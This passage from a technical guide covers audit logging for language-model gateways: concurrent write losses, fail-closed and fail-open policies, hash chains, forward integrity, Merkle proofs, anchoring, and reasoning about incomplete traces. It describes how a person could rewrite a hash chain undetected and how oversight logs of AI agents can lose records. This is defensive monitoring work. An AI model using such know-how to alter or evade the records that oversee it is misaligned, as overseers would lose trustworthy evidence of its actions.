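Two processes probably found the end of the file at the same place, and one wrote over the other's record. The test also produced 12 torn lines, which no longer held a readable record. The software that read the ledger skipped such lines without a warning, so only a separate check that counted them would have shown that anything was missing.

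After the repair, each process locked the file, added its record in a single write and then synced. Losses fell to zero in five runs each with one, two, four and eight writers, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. No process crashed in this test, so the lock and the single write must have prevented the losses. The sync guards against power cuts, which the test did not include, and probably accounts for much of the extra time.

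A gateway that sends all records through one writer avoids this fault. If gateway processes share a file, the operator should test that setup under realistic load, because a test that sends one request at a time will not reveal the problem.

Having to read the log before acting can also slow the gateway. The system in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* searches its ledger to check that nobody has already used an approval. With 50,000 lines in the ledger, finding a recent approval took 163.83 milliseconds, because the software started each search from the beginning. Searching from the end cut this to 0.83 milliseconds. Reported timings for such a system therefore need to include the size of the log, because measurements on an empty one will be too favourable.

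### Systems that stop

Sooner or later, a disk fills up or a network connection fails, and the gateway can't write to its log at all. It must then *fail closed* and stop handling requests, or *fail open* and handle them without a record. (What it does when a guard fails is a separate setting.)

HashiCorp Vault, which stores passwords and encryption keys for other software, fails closed. It writes its records to one or more *audit devices*, such as a file or a network connection. HashiCorp's *Audit devices* states that Vault will not respond to requests when no enabled device can record them, since ignoring logging failures would give attackers an opening. HashiCorp's *Blocked Audit Logging* adds that this is deliberate and has no workaround; an administrator has to make a device writable again. OpenBao, an open-source offshoot of Vault, has the same rule.

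A second audit device helps only with some failures. If one device returns an error, Vault can continue as long as another accepts the record. But if a write to any device never finishes, Vault waits for it, and requests hang even if the other device works. HashiCorp notes that this is unlikely with a local disk but can happen over a network, and its *Recover blocked audit devices* gives a network outage as an example.

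Suppose two log stores fail independently, and each is unavailable for 0.1% of the year, or about 8.8 hours. If the gateway needs only one of them, it will be without a log store for about half a minute a year. If it hangs whenever either is unreachable, it could be down for 17.5 hours, twice as long as with a single store. A gateway can avoid hanging by giving up on a write after a short time and treating the lack of a response as an error.

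Linux leaves the decision to the administrator. Its kernel, the core of the operating system, has an audit system that records security events. The manual page *auditctl(8)* lists three settings for critical errors, such as a full queue of records. Grubb (2015), in *AUDIT_SET_FAILURE(3)*, explains what each one does:

- *Silent* (0): the kernel skips the record and continues.
- *Printk* (1): the kernel sends the record to the ordinary system log. This is the default.
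- *Panic* (2): the kernel halts the machine, so that nobody can use it while audit events are being lost.

*auditctl(8)* suggests that secure environments will probably want the third setting, which halts the machine with a panic. However, the panic can also destroy log records that are still in memory.

Choosing "panic" also doesn't cover every failure. Grubb (2013), in *What constitutes -f failure?*, told an administrator that the setting applies only to the kernel. A separate program receives the records, writes them to disk and has its own error settings. An administrator who changed only the kernel's setting might wrongly expect the machine to halt when the disk filled up. A model gateway with a collector is split the same way, so its operator needs to decide what happens when each part fails.

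### Gateways that continue

AIR Blackbox, an open-source gateway for language models, takes the opposite approach and writes its audit records asynchronously. Its stated policy is "recording is best-effort, proxying is guaranteed". AIR Blackbox (2026) reports a test in which all 100 requests succeeded while both the store for prompts and answers and the telemetry collector were offline.

That is a good result for the applications behind the gateway, but the test counted only successful requests, so it doesn't show how many records survived. According to the same documentation, every model call will have a signed record, but best-effort recording can't guarantee that. The developers measured a median delay of about 0.3 milliseconds under light load and about 3 milliseconds under heavy load. These delays are low partly because no request waits for its record to be written.

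The main argument for continuing is availability, since people depend on the service and most requests are harmless. If the energy company's log store failed on a winter evening, a gateway that failed closed would leave every customer without help, including anyone asking how to report a power cut. An attacker could also shut down a gateway that fails closed simply by sending enough traffic to fill the disk.

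The argument for stopping is that logs tend to fail when something else is going wrong, such as an overload or an attack, so the missing records are not a random sample. If the gateway fails open, an attacker who can disable the log can act without being recorded. Even if every failure were accidental, a log store that is down for 8.8 hours a year would miss about 6.3 million requests at 200 requests a second, and the operator could say little about any of them if a customer complained.

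Whether a system should stop when its log fails depends on the system. Vault holds keys to other systems, so one unrecorded request could do great harm, and it makes sense for Vault to stop. The case for stopping is weaker for a chat that explains bills.

### Stopping only for high-risk actions

Many gateways handle both kinds of request. Suppose the energy company later lets the model issue refunds. If the log fails, the gateway could keep answering questions about bills but hold every refund until it can store the start record. Customers would still have most of the service.

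The gateway needs a fixed rule for this, based on what an action does. Actions such as issuing a refund, changing an account or sending an email are easy to list in advance, but the risk in a piece of text is much harder to predict. The March bill question looks harmless, yet in the blocked trace the model's draft contained another customer's address. If the log had been down, the output guard would still have blocked the draft, but nobody could have proved it later. If the guard had also missed the address, the company would have had a privacy complaint and no trace to examine. An operator who chooses this compromise accepts that it will have no record of some requests it later needs to investigate.

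Fewer requests go unrecorded if the gateway writes to a reserve log on its own disk while the main store is unreachable, then copies the records across afterwards. The gateway should also count any requests it lets through without a record, as the Linux kernel counts the audit records it has discarded. Once the main log works again, the gateway can add a record of the outage with its start, its end and the count, because a reader could otherwise mistake the gap for a period with little traffic.

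When the log is working, operators can apply the same distinction by waiting for a sync only before high-risk actions. *Names Are Not Objects* similarly makes syncing each audit record optional, but its broker always syncs a separate replay log, which presumably stops old requests from running again. If a gateway syncs selectively, investigators need to know which stages waited for a sync, because a missing start record is much weaker evidence that a stage never ran if that stage did not wait.

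Operators need to test whichever policy they choose by breaking the log on purpose. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* includes 32 cases with deliberate faults, among them a ledger that the system cannot write to. The system failed closed in 87.5% of the cases, a figure that combines the ledger faults with the others. At one point the measured rate fell to 81.2%, a difference of two cases, although the system had not become less safe. A software change had added a new write path that one of the deliberate faults did not cover, so that fault no longer had any effect. The rate recovered once the fault covered the new path too. An improvement to the logging code can therefore stop a log-failure test from working without anyone noticing.

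*Mandato* (2026), a design for enforcing signed limits on what agents may do, proposes a stricter test. The test would restart the gateway and interrupt its decision service while it is running, then compare the log with the calls that reached the systems beyond the gateway. Any call without a record would count as a defect. Because the comparison doesn't rely on the gateway's own account, it would also catch records that the gateway lost without noticing. A gateway that blocks only high-risk actions when its log fails would not pass the test as written, but its operator could still require a record of every refund.

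## Preventing and detecting changes to old records

Suppose record 7 of request 7f3a is on disk and shows that the output guard blocked a draft containing another customer's address. A manager who doesn't want to explain that draft to a regulator could open the log and change "block" to "allow", or delete the record. Syncs and replicated copies don't prevent this, because the storage would keep the altered version just as reliably.

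The operator can try to prevent changes to old records by using storage that refuses them, or try to detect changes with a later check. Schneier and Kelsey point out in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* that cryptography helps only with detection. To stop someone from deleting records, the operator needs a medium nobody can rewrite, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout.

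### Who can still change the log

The easiest place to prevent changes is the application's own code. laravel-ai-guardrails' *Append-only audit* documents a package for the Laravel web framework that logs every attempt to screen a prompt. The application normally accesses the log through a database model, a software layer that raises an error whenever other code tries to update or delete a row. The table also has no column for the time of a row's last update, because rows should never be updated.

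The developers added a purge command that bypasses this rule, because privacy law can require an operator to erase personal data. The command skips the model by sending its instructions to the database through a lower-level route, and it records who ran it. Other code could presumably do the same without recording anything. According to the documentation, anyone with direct access to the database can still alter the table.

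The developers could have enforced the rule with a database trigger that rejects updates. They chose application code because it works with every brand of database and makes refused changes easy to see in error reports. This protects reasonably well against a programmer's mistake but only weakly against the manager.

At the next level, the operator gives the gateway a database account that can add and read rows but can't update or delete them. An attacker who takes over the gateway can't alter old records through that account. A database administrator can still alter them, and anyone who controls the machine can edit the database's files directly.

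Write-once storage takes this power away from administrators, though how completely depends on the product. Data on a write-once optical disc physically can't be overwritten. Many commercial products instead use ordinary hard disks with software that refuses changes, which an insider with full privileges or physical access may be able to bypass. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, make a similar objection to "write only" appliances, whose security depends on the appliance working correctly. Even with a write-once disc, someone could burn an altered copy of the log to a new disc and throw the old one away.

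The operator can also send each record to another organisation as soon as the gateway writes it. Schneier and Kelsey regard this as a full solution where a fast, reliable connection to a trusted machine is always available. The energy company's employees can't change the other organisation's copy, although that organisation's administrators can.

| Where the protection is | Who can still change or remove old records |
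|---|---|
| Application code | Anyone who can run other code against the database, and all administrators |
| Database permissions | Database administrators, and anyone who controls the machine |
| Write-once storage | Anyone who can swap or destroy the medium, or get round the software that enforces the rule |
| Another organisation's storage | That organisation's administrators |

Every row of the table leaves somebody who can change the log, so an investigator also needs a way to check whether anyone did.

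### Linking records in a hash chain

Most detection methods use a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length value called a digest. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 32-byte digest. The same input always gives the same digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 digest.

In a hash chain, the gateway computes the digest of each record together with the digest before it:

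```
h_i = H(h_{i-1} || record_i)
```

Here H is the hash function and || means joining the two pieces end to end. The first record has no predecessor, so h_0 is an agreed starting value, such as a string of zeros.

The following log has four records, based on the trace of the blocked answer. The digests are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| i | Record | Stored digest h_i |
|---|---|---|
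| 1 | input guard: allow | a41c |
| 2 | output guard: block | 9be7 |
| 3 | release: refusal started | 20d5 |
| 4 | release: refusal sent | e83f |

Suppose the manager changes record 2 to "output guard: allow" but doesn't change the digests. A checking program computes H(a41c || record 2) and gets 57c0. The stored value is 9be7, so the program detects the edit.

The manager might therefore replace 9be7 with 57c0. Record 2 now passes the check, but when the program uses 57c0 to check record 3, it gets c19a instead of the 20d5 in the log. To remove this mismatch, the manager must also replace h_3 and then h_4, which becomes 7b62.

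After that, every check succeeds. The manager needed no secret to do this because the hash function is public, and a computer can recalculate a long chain quickly. The only trace of the edit is that the log now ends in 7b62 instead of e83f, which helps only if somebody kept e83f where the manager couldn't reach it. A hash chain therefore makes it possible to protect a whole log by protecting one short value.

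*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) proves a result of this kind for a system that checks a robot's planned actions against a mission signed by its operator. The system keeps a hash chain of every decision to accept an action, reject it or ask for approval. If a trusted outside service holds the final digest, an attacker can't change, insert, delete or reorder earlier records undetected without breaking the hash function. The inputs to the hash function begin to differ at the first altered record. If the original and altered logs still end in the same digest, two different inputs must have produced the same output at that record or later.

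The proof also requires an unambiguous way of turning records into bytes. If a gateway just joined its fields together, the values 12 and 3 would give the same text as 1 and 23, and someone could swap one pair for the other without changing the digest. JSON, the text format that many logs use, can cause false alarms because it allows a program to write the same fields in a different order, which changes the digest of a record that nobody has touched. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid this by using a strict form of CBOR, a binary format that fixes the order of fields and the way numbers are written.

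### Forward integrity and keys that the gateway destroys

The manager's forgery worked because anyone can compute a digest. A message authentication code is a digest that requires a secret key, so the operator can make forgery harder by adding one to every record. *OpenClaw PRISM* (Li, 2026) describes a security layer for agent gateways that protects its chained audit records this way. Someone who can edit the log file but can't read the key can't produce valid codes. An attacker who controls the whole machine can probably read the key too, and Li excludes that case from the attacks the design is meant to withstand.

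Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, address exactly that case. Their idea is to keep changing the key and destroy the old ones. In their scheme, the logging machine and a trusted machine first share a secret key, A_0. The logging machine then does the following for each record *j*:

1. It extends the hash chain to include the record.
2. It computes an authentication code for the new end of the chain with the current key, A_j, and stores the code with the record.
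3. It computes the next key by hashing the current one, A_{j+1} = H("Increment Hash", A_j), and erases A_j.

An attacker who takes over after record 500 finds A_501 in memory. Hash functions can't practically be run backwards, so the attacker can't recover A_500 or any earlier key. The attacker can delete old records but can't replace them with others that pass the check. The trusted machine still has A_0, so it can compute every later key and verify the whole log. The full scheme also encrypts each record with a key derived from A_j, so the attacker can't read old records either.

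Bellare and Yee named this property in *Forward Integrity for Secure Audit Logs* (1997). A log has forward integrity if the records made before an attacker takes over remain protected. Later records are not protected, because the machine will then write whatever the attacker wants. Record 500 is also unprotected if the attacker takes over in the brief gap between the machine writing that record and erasing A_500.

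The scheme depends on the machine erasing its old keys. This is harder on a cloud machine, where a routine memory snapshot could preserve an old key for months. The scheme also limits who can check the log, because anyone who holds A_0 can forge records as well as verify them. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) uses public-key cryptography so that an outsider can verify the log without being able to forge it.

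Schneier and Kelsey also suggest having several logging machines record one another's latest digests. If gateway-1 sends its digest to gateway-2 every few minutes, an attacker who later takes over gateway-1 can't rewrite its earlier records without contradicting the digests in gateway-2's log. An outsider would find it much harder to change records unnoticed, but an administrator in charge of both machines could still alter both logs.

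Forward integrity assumes the machine could be trusted until somebody attacked it. In a dispute between a customer and the energy company, the customer may not accept that assumption, because the company itself could have altered the log. Crosby and Wallach assume instead that the party keeping the log is never trustworthy and must keep proving to outsiders that it has changed nothing.

### Merkle trees and short proofs

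A long hash chain is a poor tool for such proofs. To show that a record belongs to the chain that ends in a known digest, the operator has to supply everything from that record onwards. Crosby and Wallach estimate that in a log of 80 million events, a proof for one randomly chosen event might take 800 megabytes. Their prototype needs 3 kilobytes for the same proof.

The saving comes from arranging the digests in a Merkle tree instead of a line. The gateway hashes each record separately, then hashes the digests in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until only one digest is left. For four records the tree looks like this:

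```
                 root
              /        \
          d12            d34
         /   \          /   \
       d1     d2      d3     d4
       |      |       |      |
     rec. 1  rec. 2  rec. 3  rec. 4
```

The digest d12 is H(d1 || d2), and the root is H(d12 || d34). A change to any record changes the root.

An *inclusion proof* shows that a record is in the log. Suppose an auditor has the root, and the company hands over record 2 with the digests d1 and d34. The auditor hashes record 2 to get d2, combines it with d1 to get d12, and combines that with d34. If the result matches the root, record 2 is the one the company originally put in the tree. The auditor doesn't need to read records 1, 3 and 4, which may concern other customers. In a log of a million records, the proof needs only 20 digests, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

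A *consistency proof* shows that a newer log still contains everything in an older one. Suppose the auditor received one root yesterday, when the log had three records, and another today, when it has seven. The company supplies five digests: d12, d3, d4, d56 and d7. The auditor should be able to rebuild yesterday's root from d12 and d3 alone, treating the later places as empty, and today's root from all five. If both match, the auditor has established, without reading the first three records, that nobody has altered them since yesterday.

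These proofs are useless unless somebody asks for them. Crosby and Wallach note that an operator who knows nobody will check a record can alter it without being caught. They therefore require the programs that submit events to send each signed root to independent auditors immediately, and they assume that at least one auditor is honest. The auditors must also compare the roots they receive, in case the operator has shown them different ones. At the energy company, the program that submits requests is the company's own chat application, so it would have to send the roots to somebody outside the company.

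The computation needed to maintain the tree was already manageable in 2009. The prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core and 10,500 when other machines did the signing. The large gateway in the earlier example, with 200 requests a second and nine records for each, would need to log 1,800 records a second.

The best-known use of these trees is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Laurie, Langley and Kasper published its specification, RFC 6962, in 2013, and RFC 9162 revised it in 2021. *Auditable logs?* (Nordberg, 2014) recommends Crosby and Wallach's approach to someone who wants an auditable log and notes that Certificate Transparency uses it. The terms "inclusion proof" and "consistency proof" come from Certificate Transparency; Crosby and Wallach call these membership proofs and incremental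 proofs.

### Anchors

A root or final digest helps an investigator only if they can be sure it is the original. An *anchor* is a digest of the log stored with a party who cannot be made to change it. In the four-record example, an outside auditor who received e83f at 10:05 would know something was wrong with a log ending in 7b62.

The anchor protects only the records that existed when the gateway made it, so anything written since the last anchor can still be completely rewritten. At 1,800 records a second, a gateway that anchors once an hour leaves up to about 6.5 million records exposed, and one that anchors every minute leaves up to 108,000. Chepuri and Srivastava suggest basing the frequency on risk. A high-risk robot might anchor its log after every privileged action, while a simulator could wait until the end of each mission.

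The energy company could do something similar if its model issued refunds. It could anchor immediately after each refund and once a minute otherwise.

### A test of each layer

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured what each of these methods adds. Their Agent Flight Recorder (September 2026) logs the actions of software agents, and they tested it in five configurations, each keeping the features of the one before. The first wrote plain JSON, the second used fixed fields in CBOR, the third added a SHA-256 chain, the fourth grouped every 100 events into a Merkle tree, and the fifth anchored a digest of each group on a public blockchain.

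The tampering tests used a synthetic log of 10,000 events. They covered an edit, a deletion and a change of order at each of ten positions: eight spread through the interior and the last two events. Separate tests covered forks, in which the operator keeps two versions of the history that share a beginning and shows a different one to each party. The table gives the detection rates, along with the time and storage needed to record an event.

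| Configuration | Edits | Deletions | Reordering | Forks | Median time | 99th percentile | Bytes per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain JSON | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20.3 µs | 30.7 µs | 272 |
| Fixed fields in CBOR | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.0 µs | 10.0 µs | 476 |
| Hash chain added | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% | 48.2 µs | 76.8 µs | 477 |
| Merkle trees added | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 48.8 µs | 4.1 ms | 512 |
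| Anchors added | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 47.6 µs | 30.0 ms | 512 |

There were no false alarms in any configuration.

With the chain alone, the checking program detected edits at nine of the ten positions tested and missed the edit to the last event. In this design, each event contains the digest of the one before it, so no event holds the digest of the last one. The 90% detection rate depends on how many positions were tested. Editing each of the 10,000 events in turn would have given a rate of 99.99%. The missed edit matters in practice because the newest record may well be the one that somebody wants to change.

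The Merkle tree closed this gap because the recorder had already saved a digest of every event in the group, including the last. But the attacks were simple and evidently left the later digests unchanged, because an attacker who recalculated the whole chain, as the manager did above, would have passed the chain's check at every position. An attacker who could also rebuild the trees would pass the fourth configuration's check. The anchor was the only protection in the test against that attacker.

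In the fork test, Bindschaedler and colleagues recorded and anchored one version of the history, then made another with a separate recorder and compared it with the anchored digests. All ten forks failed to match. Without the anchors, an investigator could not have identified the original by checking the two versions, because neither contained anything wrong.

Recording an event with everything switched on took a median of about 48 microseconds, compared with 20.3 for plain JSON logging. The paper's summary describes the full 48 microseconds as overhead. At that rate, nine records would add less than half a millisecond to the time taken to answer a customer's question about a bill. The 99th percentile is much higher because one event in every hundred completes a group. Building the tree then takes about 4 milliseconds, and preparing and signing the blockchain transaction takes about another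 26. A gateway should do this work in the background so that customers don't have to wait for it.

These timings come from one Apple computer running a Python prototype. The researchers also replayed 38 events from five real runs of a coding agent, and the full system took about 14 microseconds longer than plain logging at the median. They ran the timing tests 30 times but the tampering tests only once. Repeating the tampering tests would probably change little, since the same change to a record either breaks a digest every time or never does.

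The recorder has the same limit as Schneier and Kelsey's scheme. Once an attacker controls the machine, the chain and the anchors will preserve any false records the attacker creates. If the company loses both the log and the stored texts, a digest on a blockchain proves that something existed, but the company can't recover the contents from it. To recover records that an attacker has cut from the end of the log, the company needs a copy on another machine. A shortened chain is still valid, so no one can tell from its digests alone whether someone cut it deliberately or a crash shortened it.

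### Where to deposit the anchor

Bindschaedler and colleagues argue for a public blockchain, a ledger kept by many independent computers. They built and tested only the blockchain version, so their comparison with three alternatives rests on reasoning about whom each option requires people to trust.

The cheapest alternative is a *signed digest*, which the operator signs with a private key and anyone with the matching public key can verify. AWS offers digest files for CloudTrail, its log of activity in customers' cloud accounts. They are useful when a company suspects one of its own employees, but everyone must trust AWS, which is a problem if AWS is a party to the dispute. An operator that signs its own digests can later sign a different digest for the same period, so the signature becomes an anchor only when the operator has delivered it to someone who will keep it.

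A *timestamping authority* receives a digest, adds the time and signs both, so it never needs to read the log. If the manager rewrites the April log in June, no honest authority will give the new version an April timestamp. However, a timestamp doesn't show that a version is the only one, because the company could have prepared two versions in April and had both stamped.

A *transparency log* publishes the digests it receives, much as Certificate Transparency publishes certificates. Anyone who checks the log can then see whether it contains two digests for the same period. The parties have to agree on a log and watch it. The log's operator could in principle show different contents to different people, so auditors need to compare the roots they see.

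With a *public blockchain*, the parties don't have to agree in advance on an organisation to trust. In the Flight Recorder, if one operator submits two digests for the same group of events, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misconduct. This helps, but a verifier still has to find out which blockchain account belongs to the operator and get the records and proofs from somebody. If the energy company told its regulator about one account and its customers about another, it could keep a separate history in each.

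The price of anchoring depends mainly on which blockchain the operator uses and how often it anchors. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing charge for 100 anchors on a test network, then used assumed fees to estimate the cost in dollars. For 100,000 events in groups of 100, their estimate was $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. Groups of ten would cost ten times as much but leave fewer events exposed.

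Groups of 100 records are too small for a busy gateway. At 1,800 records a second, the gateway would need about 1.56 million anchors a day, which would cost about $3,570 on the cheaper network at the same prices. Anchoring once a minute would cost about $3.30 a day on that network and nearly $10,000 a day on the main blockchain.

The test results support anchoring in general more than they support blockchains. The forks failed because they didn't match an outside digest, and a digest in an auditor's safe would have exposed them just as well. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a hash chain on write-once storage is enough for a company's internal audits. Where two parties have already agreed on an auditor, they think a timestamping authority or a transparency log may be cheaper and simpler. This applies to the energy company, which knows who its regulator is. It could send the regulator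 a timestamped digest every minute without keeping a blockchain account. The argument for a blockchain is stronger when two companies' agents deal with each other and the companies share no auditor.

All of these options require someone to notice if the anchors stop. The Flight Recorder continues to log when the blockchain is unavailable, so the unprotected period grows until the connection returns. An operator could also delay an anchor on purpose to gain time to rewrite records. A regulator that expects a digest every minute can ask about a missing one the same day, but if it first checks a year later, it will have much less evidence to investigate the gap with.

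### Records that were never written

All these methods protect a log's *integrity*, meaning that its records are the ones originally written, but none of them establishes its *completeness*, meaning that the gateway recorded everything it did. If an engineer bypasses the gateway and sends a customer's message straight to the model provider, the log will have no record of the message, but its chain will still be intact and its anchors will still match.

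Bindschaedler and colleagues list completeness first among their system's limits and say they did not set out to guarantee it. Because each anchored digest also depends on the one before, a verifier can detect that a whole group of events is missing, but not that the operator kept an event out of a group before the recorder processed it. Chepuri and Srivastava likewise note that their proof assumes the robot's gate created its records correctly. In Li's system, the guards continue to enforce their policies even if some audit records fail to arrive, so an intact chain doesn't show that the log contains every decision.

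Sequence numbers and start records can reveal that a record is missing from a trace, but an operator who omits an entire request leaves no gap in any trace.

One possible remedy is to run the gateway in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can issue a signed statement of which program it is running. An outsider could compare that statement with a published version of the gateway known to record every request. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave this for future work and warn that someone might steal the signing key or bypass the protected program.

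A simpler check is to compare the log of everyday traffic with the model provider's bill. *Mandato* proposes a similar comparison for testing. If the provider charged the energy company for 10,412 calls in a day and the log shows 10,400 model calls, including retries, twelve calls are missing from the log, even if its digests are valid.

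## What can be concluded when the last record is missing

Comparing the log with the model provider's bill can reveal a request that left no records. More often, the log contains the beginning of a request but not its end. Suppose an investigator looks up request 7f3a and finds only records 1 to 6 of the blocked trace. The output guard was due to examine the draft at 10:04:09.885, and there are no later records. The customer may have received the draft, a refusal or no reply. The way the gateway writes its log determines how many of these outcomes the investigator can rule out.

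### Six causes of a partial trace

The same six records could be left by any of these causes:

| Cause | What happened to the request | Other signs in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Still running | The output guard is still examining the draft | More records appear later |
| Crash | The gateway process died during the check | Every trace that the process was handling stops at about the same time |
| Guard timeout | The guard never answered, and the gateway gave up without recording it | The gateway continues with other requests, and other traces may stop at the same stage |
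| Client disconnection | The chat application closed the connection, which ended the work | The gateway continues with other requests, and traces stop at various stages |
| Lost records | The gateway finished the request, but records 7 to 9 never reached storage | Other traces may have gaps too |
| Truncation | Somebody deleted the end of the log | All traces stop at the same place, as they would after a crash |

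A timeout or a disconnection shouldn't leave a partial trace, because the gateway is still running and can write a finish record with the outcome "timeout" or "cancelled". The trace stays open when the code that writes this record never runs. *OpenTelemetry and timeouts*, a discussion on an Elixir programming language forum, gives an example. When a client gave up early, the server terminated the process handling the request, so the code never ended the span for the step in progress. The developer received the span for the whole request but not the one they most wanted, which covered the slow step that had made the client give up.

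Neighbouring traces often help identify a crash. A gateway that handles 200 requests a second, each lasting 3.7 seconds, has about 740 in progress at any moment. If one process handles them all, a crash leaves about 740 partial traces that end at about the same time. A single partial trace among hundreds of complete ones suggests a timeout, a disconnection or a lost record.

Lost records can produce many partial traces. If the collector lost one record in a thousand at random, the same gateway would produce about 17,280 traces a day without a terminal record, even if every customer received a reply.

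### The example trace cut at five points

The position of the last record narrows down what could have happened. The table below assumes that the gateway has stopped working on the request, nobody has altered the log, and no answer can bypass the gateway. It also assumes the write-before-act rule, under which each stage begins only after its start record is durable.

| Last record | Known | Unknown | Excluded |
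|---|---|---|---|
| 2, input guard start | The customer's message arrived | Whether the input guard ran, and its verdict | A model call, an output guard verdict and any release |
| 4, model call start | The input guard allowed the message | Whether the provider received it | An output guard verdict and any release |
| 6, output guard start | The model returned draft p3 | Whether the output guard ran, and its verdict | Any release |
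| 7, output guard finish | The output guard blocked p3 | What the gateway was going to do about it | Any release |
| 8, release start | The output guard blocked p3, and the gateway was about to send refusal p4 | Whether the customer received all, part or none of p4 | Release of p3 |

If a trace ends at record 6, the customer received nothing, but we cannot conclude that the guard stopped the answer, because the guard may never have received the draft.

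If the trace ends at record 7, it shows the guard's verdict but not which action was enforced, because the guard may have been running on a trial basis. The operator's settings at the time might show whether it was, but the customer received nothing in either case.

Record 8 rules out the release of p3 because the gateway would have needed another start record to send it. If the payload store has lost p4, the investigator still knows that the gateway was about to send a text other than p3, but can't confirm that the text was a refusal.

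### When a missing record shows that nothing happened

To conclude from a missing "release started" record that nothing was released, the investigator must know that any release would have left such a record in the log. This requires three conditions:

1. **All releases pass through the gateway.** Otherwise an employee or another program could send the draft by a route that leaves no record.
2. **The gateway makes the start record durable before it releases anything.** Otherwise it could send the draft and then crash with the record still in memory.
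3. **The log is intact when the investigator reads it.** Otherwise the record may have existed and then disappeared.

When all three hold, every release leaves a start record, so a missing start record means there was no release. If any of them fails, the record could be missing whether or not there was a release, so the outcome is unknown.

The conclusion also holds only up to the last moment the log covers. A request that is still running could produce a release a second after the investigator reads the file. If another machine took over the request, its records may be in a different file, so the investigator has to search all the files before treating a record as missing. If the gateway fails open when its log is unavailable, the investigator cannot infer anything from records missing during an outage.

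A missing record can still be useful evidence when the log is buffered. Suppose the gateway empties its buffer once a second and crashes at 10:04:15, leaving a trace that ends at record 6. The record of a release at the usual time, 10:04:10.790, would have reached storage by 10:04:11.790 at the latest. Its absence is therefore fairly good evidence against a release at that time, but no evidence about the last second before the crash. If the gateway had crashed at 10:04:11 instead, record 8 could easily have still been in the buffer, and the investigator would learn almost nothing from its absence.

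### Counting unknown outcomes

Statistics should also report unknown outcomes as unknown. Suppose the output guard handled 10,000 drafts in a day, and the log shows that it allowed 9,800 and blocked 150 but contains no verdict for the other 50. The block rate is 1.5% if the operator counts those 50 as allowed and 2.0% if it counts them as blocked. The log shows only that the rate was somewhere in that range.

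Leaving out the 50 missing verdicts gives 1.51%, but this assumes that they resemble the recorded ones. They may not, because a hostile text that crashes the guard would be more likely to end up among the 50.

Software can easily misclassify unknown cases. A query that counts every request without a "block" record as allowed will include all the crashes. *VAST* (Wan, 2026) documents a similar error in a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can break into simulated business software. When an agent fails, a program tries to label the reason. It first looks for a server error code. If it finds none on one of the harder tasks, it may check whether the agent ever inspected a draft in the workflow and whether the agent ever tried to amend one. An agent that did neither gets the label "missed_hidden_transition", which suggests that it overlooked a step it needed to find.

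An agent that stopped before making any requests had also done neither, so it received the same label in the raw output. Wan separates these runs from the others in the published tables, but someone who used only the raw labels would have counted them as failures of reasoning. The program should have checked that a run contained requests before labeling it by what those requests lacked. A gateway's reporting software needs the same check before it counts a verdict.

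### "Did not occur" or "was not recorded"

Nian and colleagues meet this problem when measuring how much of an agent's run its log covers. Their measure, Lifecycle Phase Coverage, is the fraction of the run's phases, such as retries, approvals and handovers between agents, that appear in the log. To calculate it, an auditor has to know which phases took place, but can't tell from the measure alone whether a phase did not occur or occurred without leaving a record. Nian and colleagues call this an open measurement problem and suggest that explicit markers on entering and leaving each phase may be necessary.

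The gateway's start and finish records are markers of this kind. For any one stage, an investigator may find the following:

| Records of the stage | What they show |
|---|---|
| Start and finish | The stage ran and ended with the recorded outcome |
| Start only | The gateway was about to begin the stage, and its outcome is unknown |
| Neither, but a record marked "skipped" | The gateway left the stage out deliberately |
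| Neither, but records of a later stage that requires it | Records are missing from the log, or the gateway skipped a required stage |
| Neither, and nothing later | The trace never reached the stage, if the three conditions above hold; otherwise unknown |

Markers solve most of the problem for stages that every request must pass through, but they help less with optional stages. For example, a gateway might sometimes ask an employee to approve an answer. If the log has lost both records of an approval, the remaining records may look identical to those of a request that needed no approval. Sequence numbers can distinguish the two cases, because the lost records leave two numbers missing.

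A record lost from the end of a trace leaves no gap in the numbering, so the investigator still has to ask whether the next start record could have disappeared. This is easier to answer than whether the next stage took place, and the operator can prepare for it with the restart test proposed in *Mandato*.

Even a log with all the markers may lack a field that a policy needs. Nian and colleagues prove that if none of the relevant records contains that field, the policy can't be checked, however many events are in the log. Checking the rule "never release a draft that a guard has blocked" requires the payload reference in both the guard's finish record and the release's start record. Without those references, a block followed by a release could be a violation or a properly delivered refusal.

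### Spans that never reach the log

OpenTelemetry's standard tracing output has no separate start records, so a stage that is running when the process crashes will be missing from that output. OpenTelemetry's *Tracing SDK* specifies the library that applications use to produce spans. It requires two built-in processors, which prepare spans for an exporter to send elsewhere. Both pass on only finished spans, the simple processor as soon as each one finishes and the batching processor in groups.

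Suppose the gateway uses the simple processor and crashes at 10:04:10.200, during the output guard's check. The spans for the input guard and the model call have ended and may already be in storage. The spans for the output guard and the whole request are still open, so they are lost. An investigator finds an allowed message and a completed model call, but no record of the output guard. If the draft made the guard crash, the span that would have helped identify the fault is missing.

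The batching processor can lose more because by default it waits up to 5 seconds between exports. Request 7f3a takes only 3.7 seconds, so a crash could remove all of its spans. A busy gateway sends its spans sooner because the processor also exports whenever 512 have accumulated. At 200 requests a second with five spans each, this happens about every half second.

Spans can also disappear without a crash. The default queue holds 2,048 spans, and the processor drops any that arrive while the queue is full. If an export hung for the default limit of 30 seconds, the busy gateway would fill the queue in about two seconds and then drop about 28,000 spans, including spans from requests that had finished normally.

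In 2024, Newberg, the chief technology officer of Embrace, which makes monitoring software for mobile apps, described a workaround for spans that are lost when an app is killed. Some of Embrace's customers had crashes that began when a user started a large upload and then switched to another app. The phone's operating system killed the first app before the upload finished, so the span for the upload would never have been exported. Embrace's software now saves snapshots of running spans, without an end time, and sends them separately from finished ones. When the app next starts after a crash, the software turns any remaining snapshots into failed spans.

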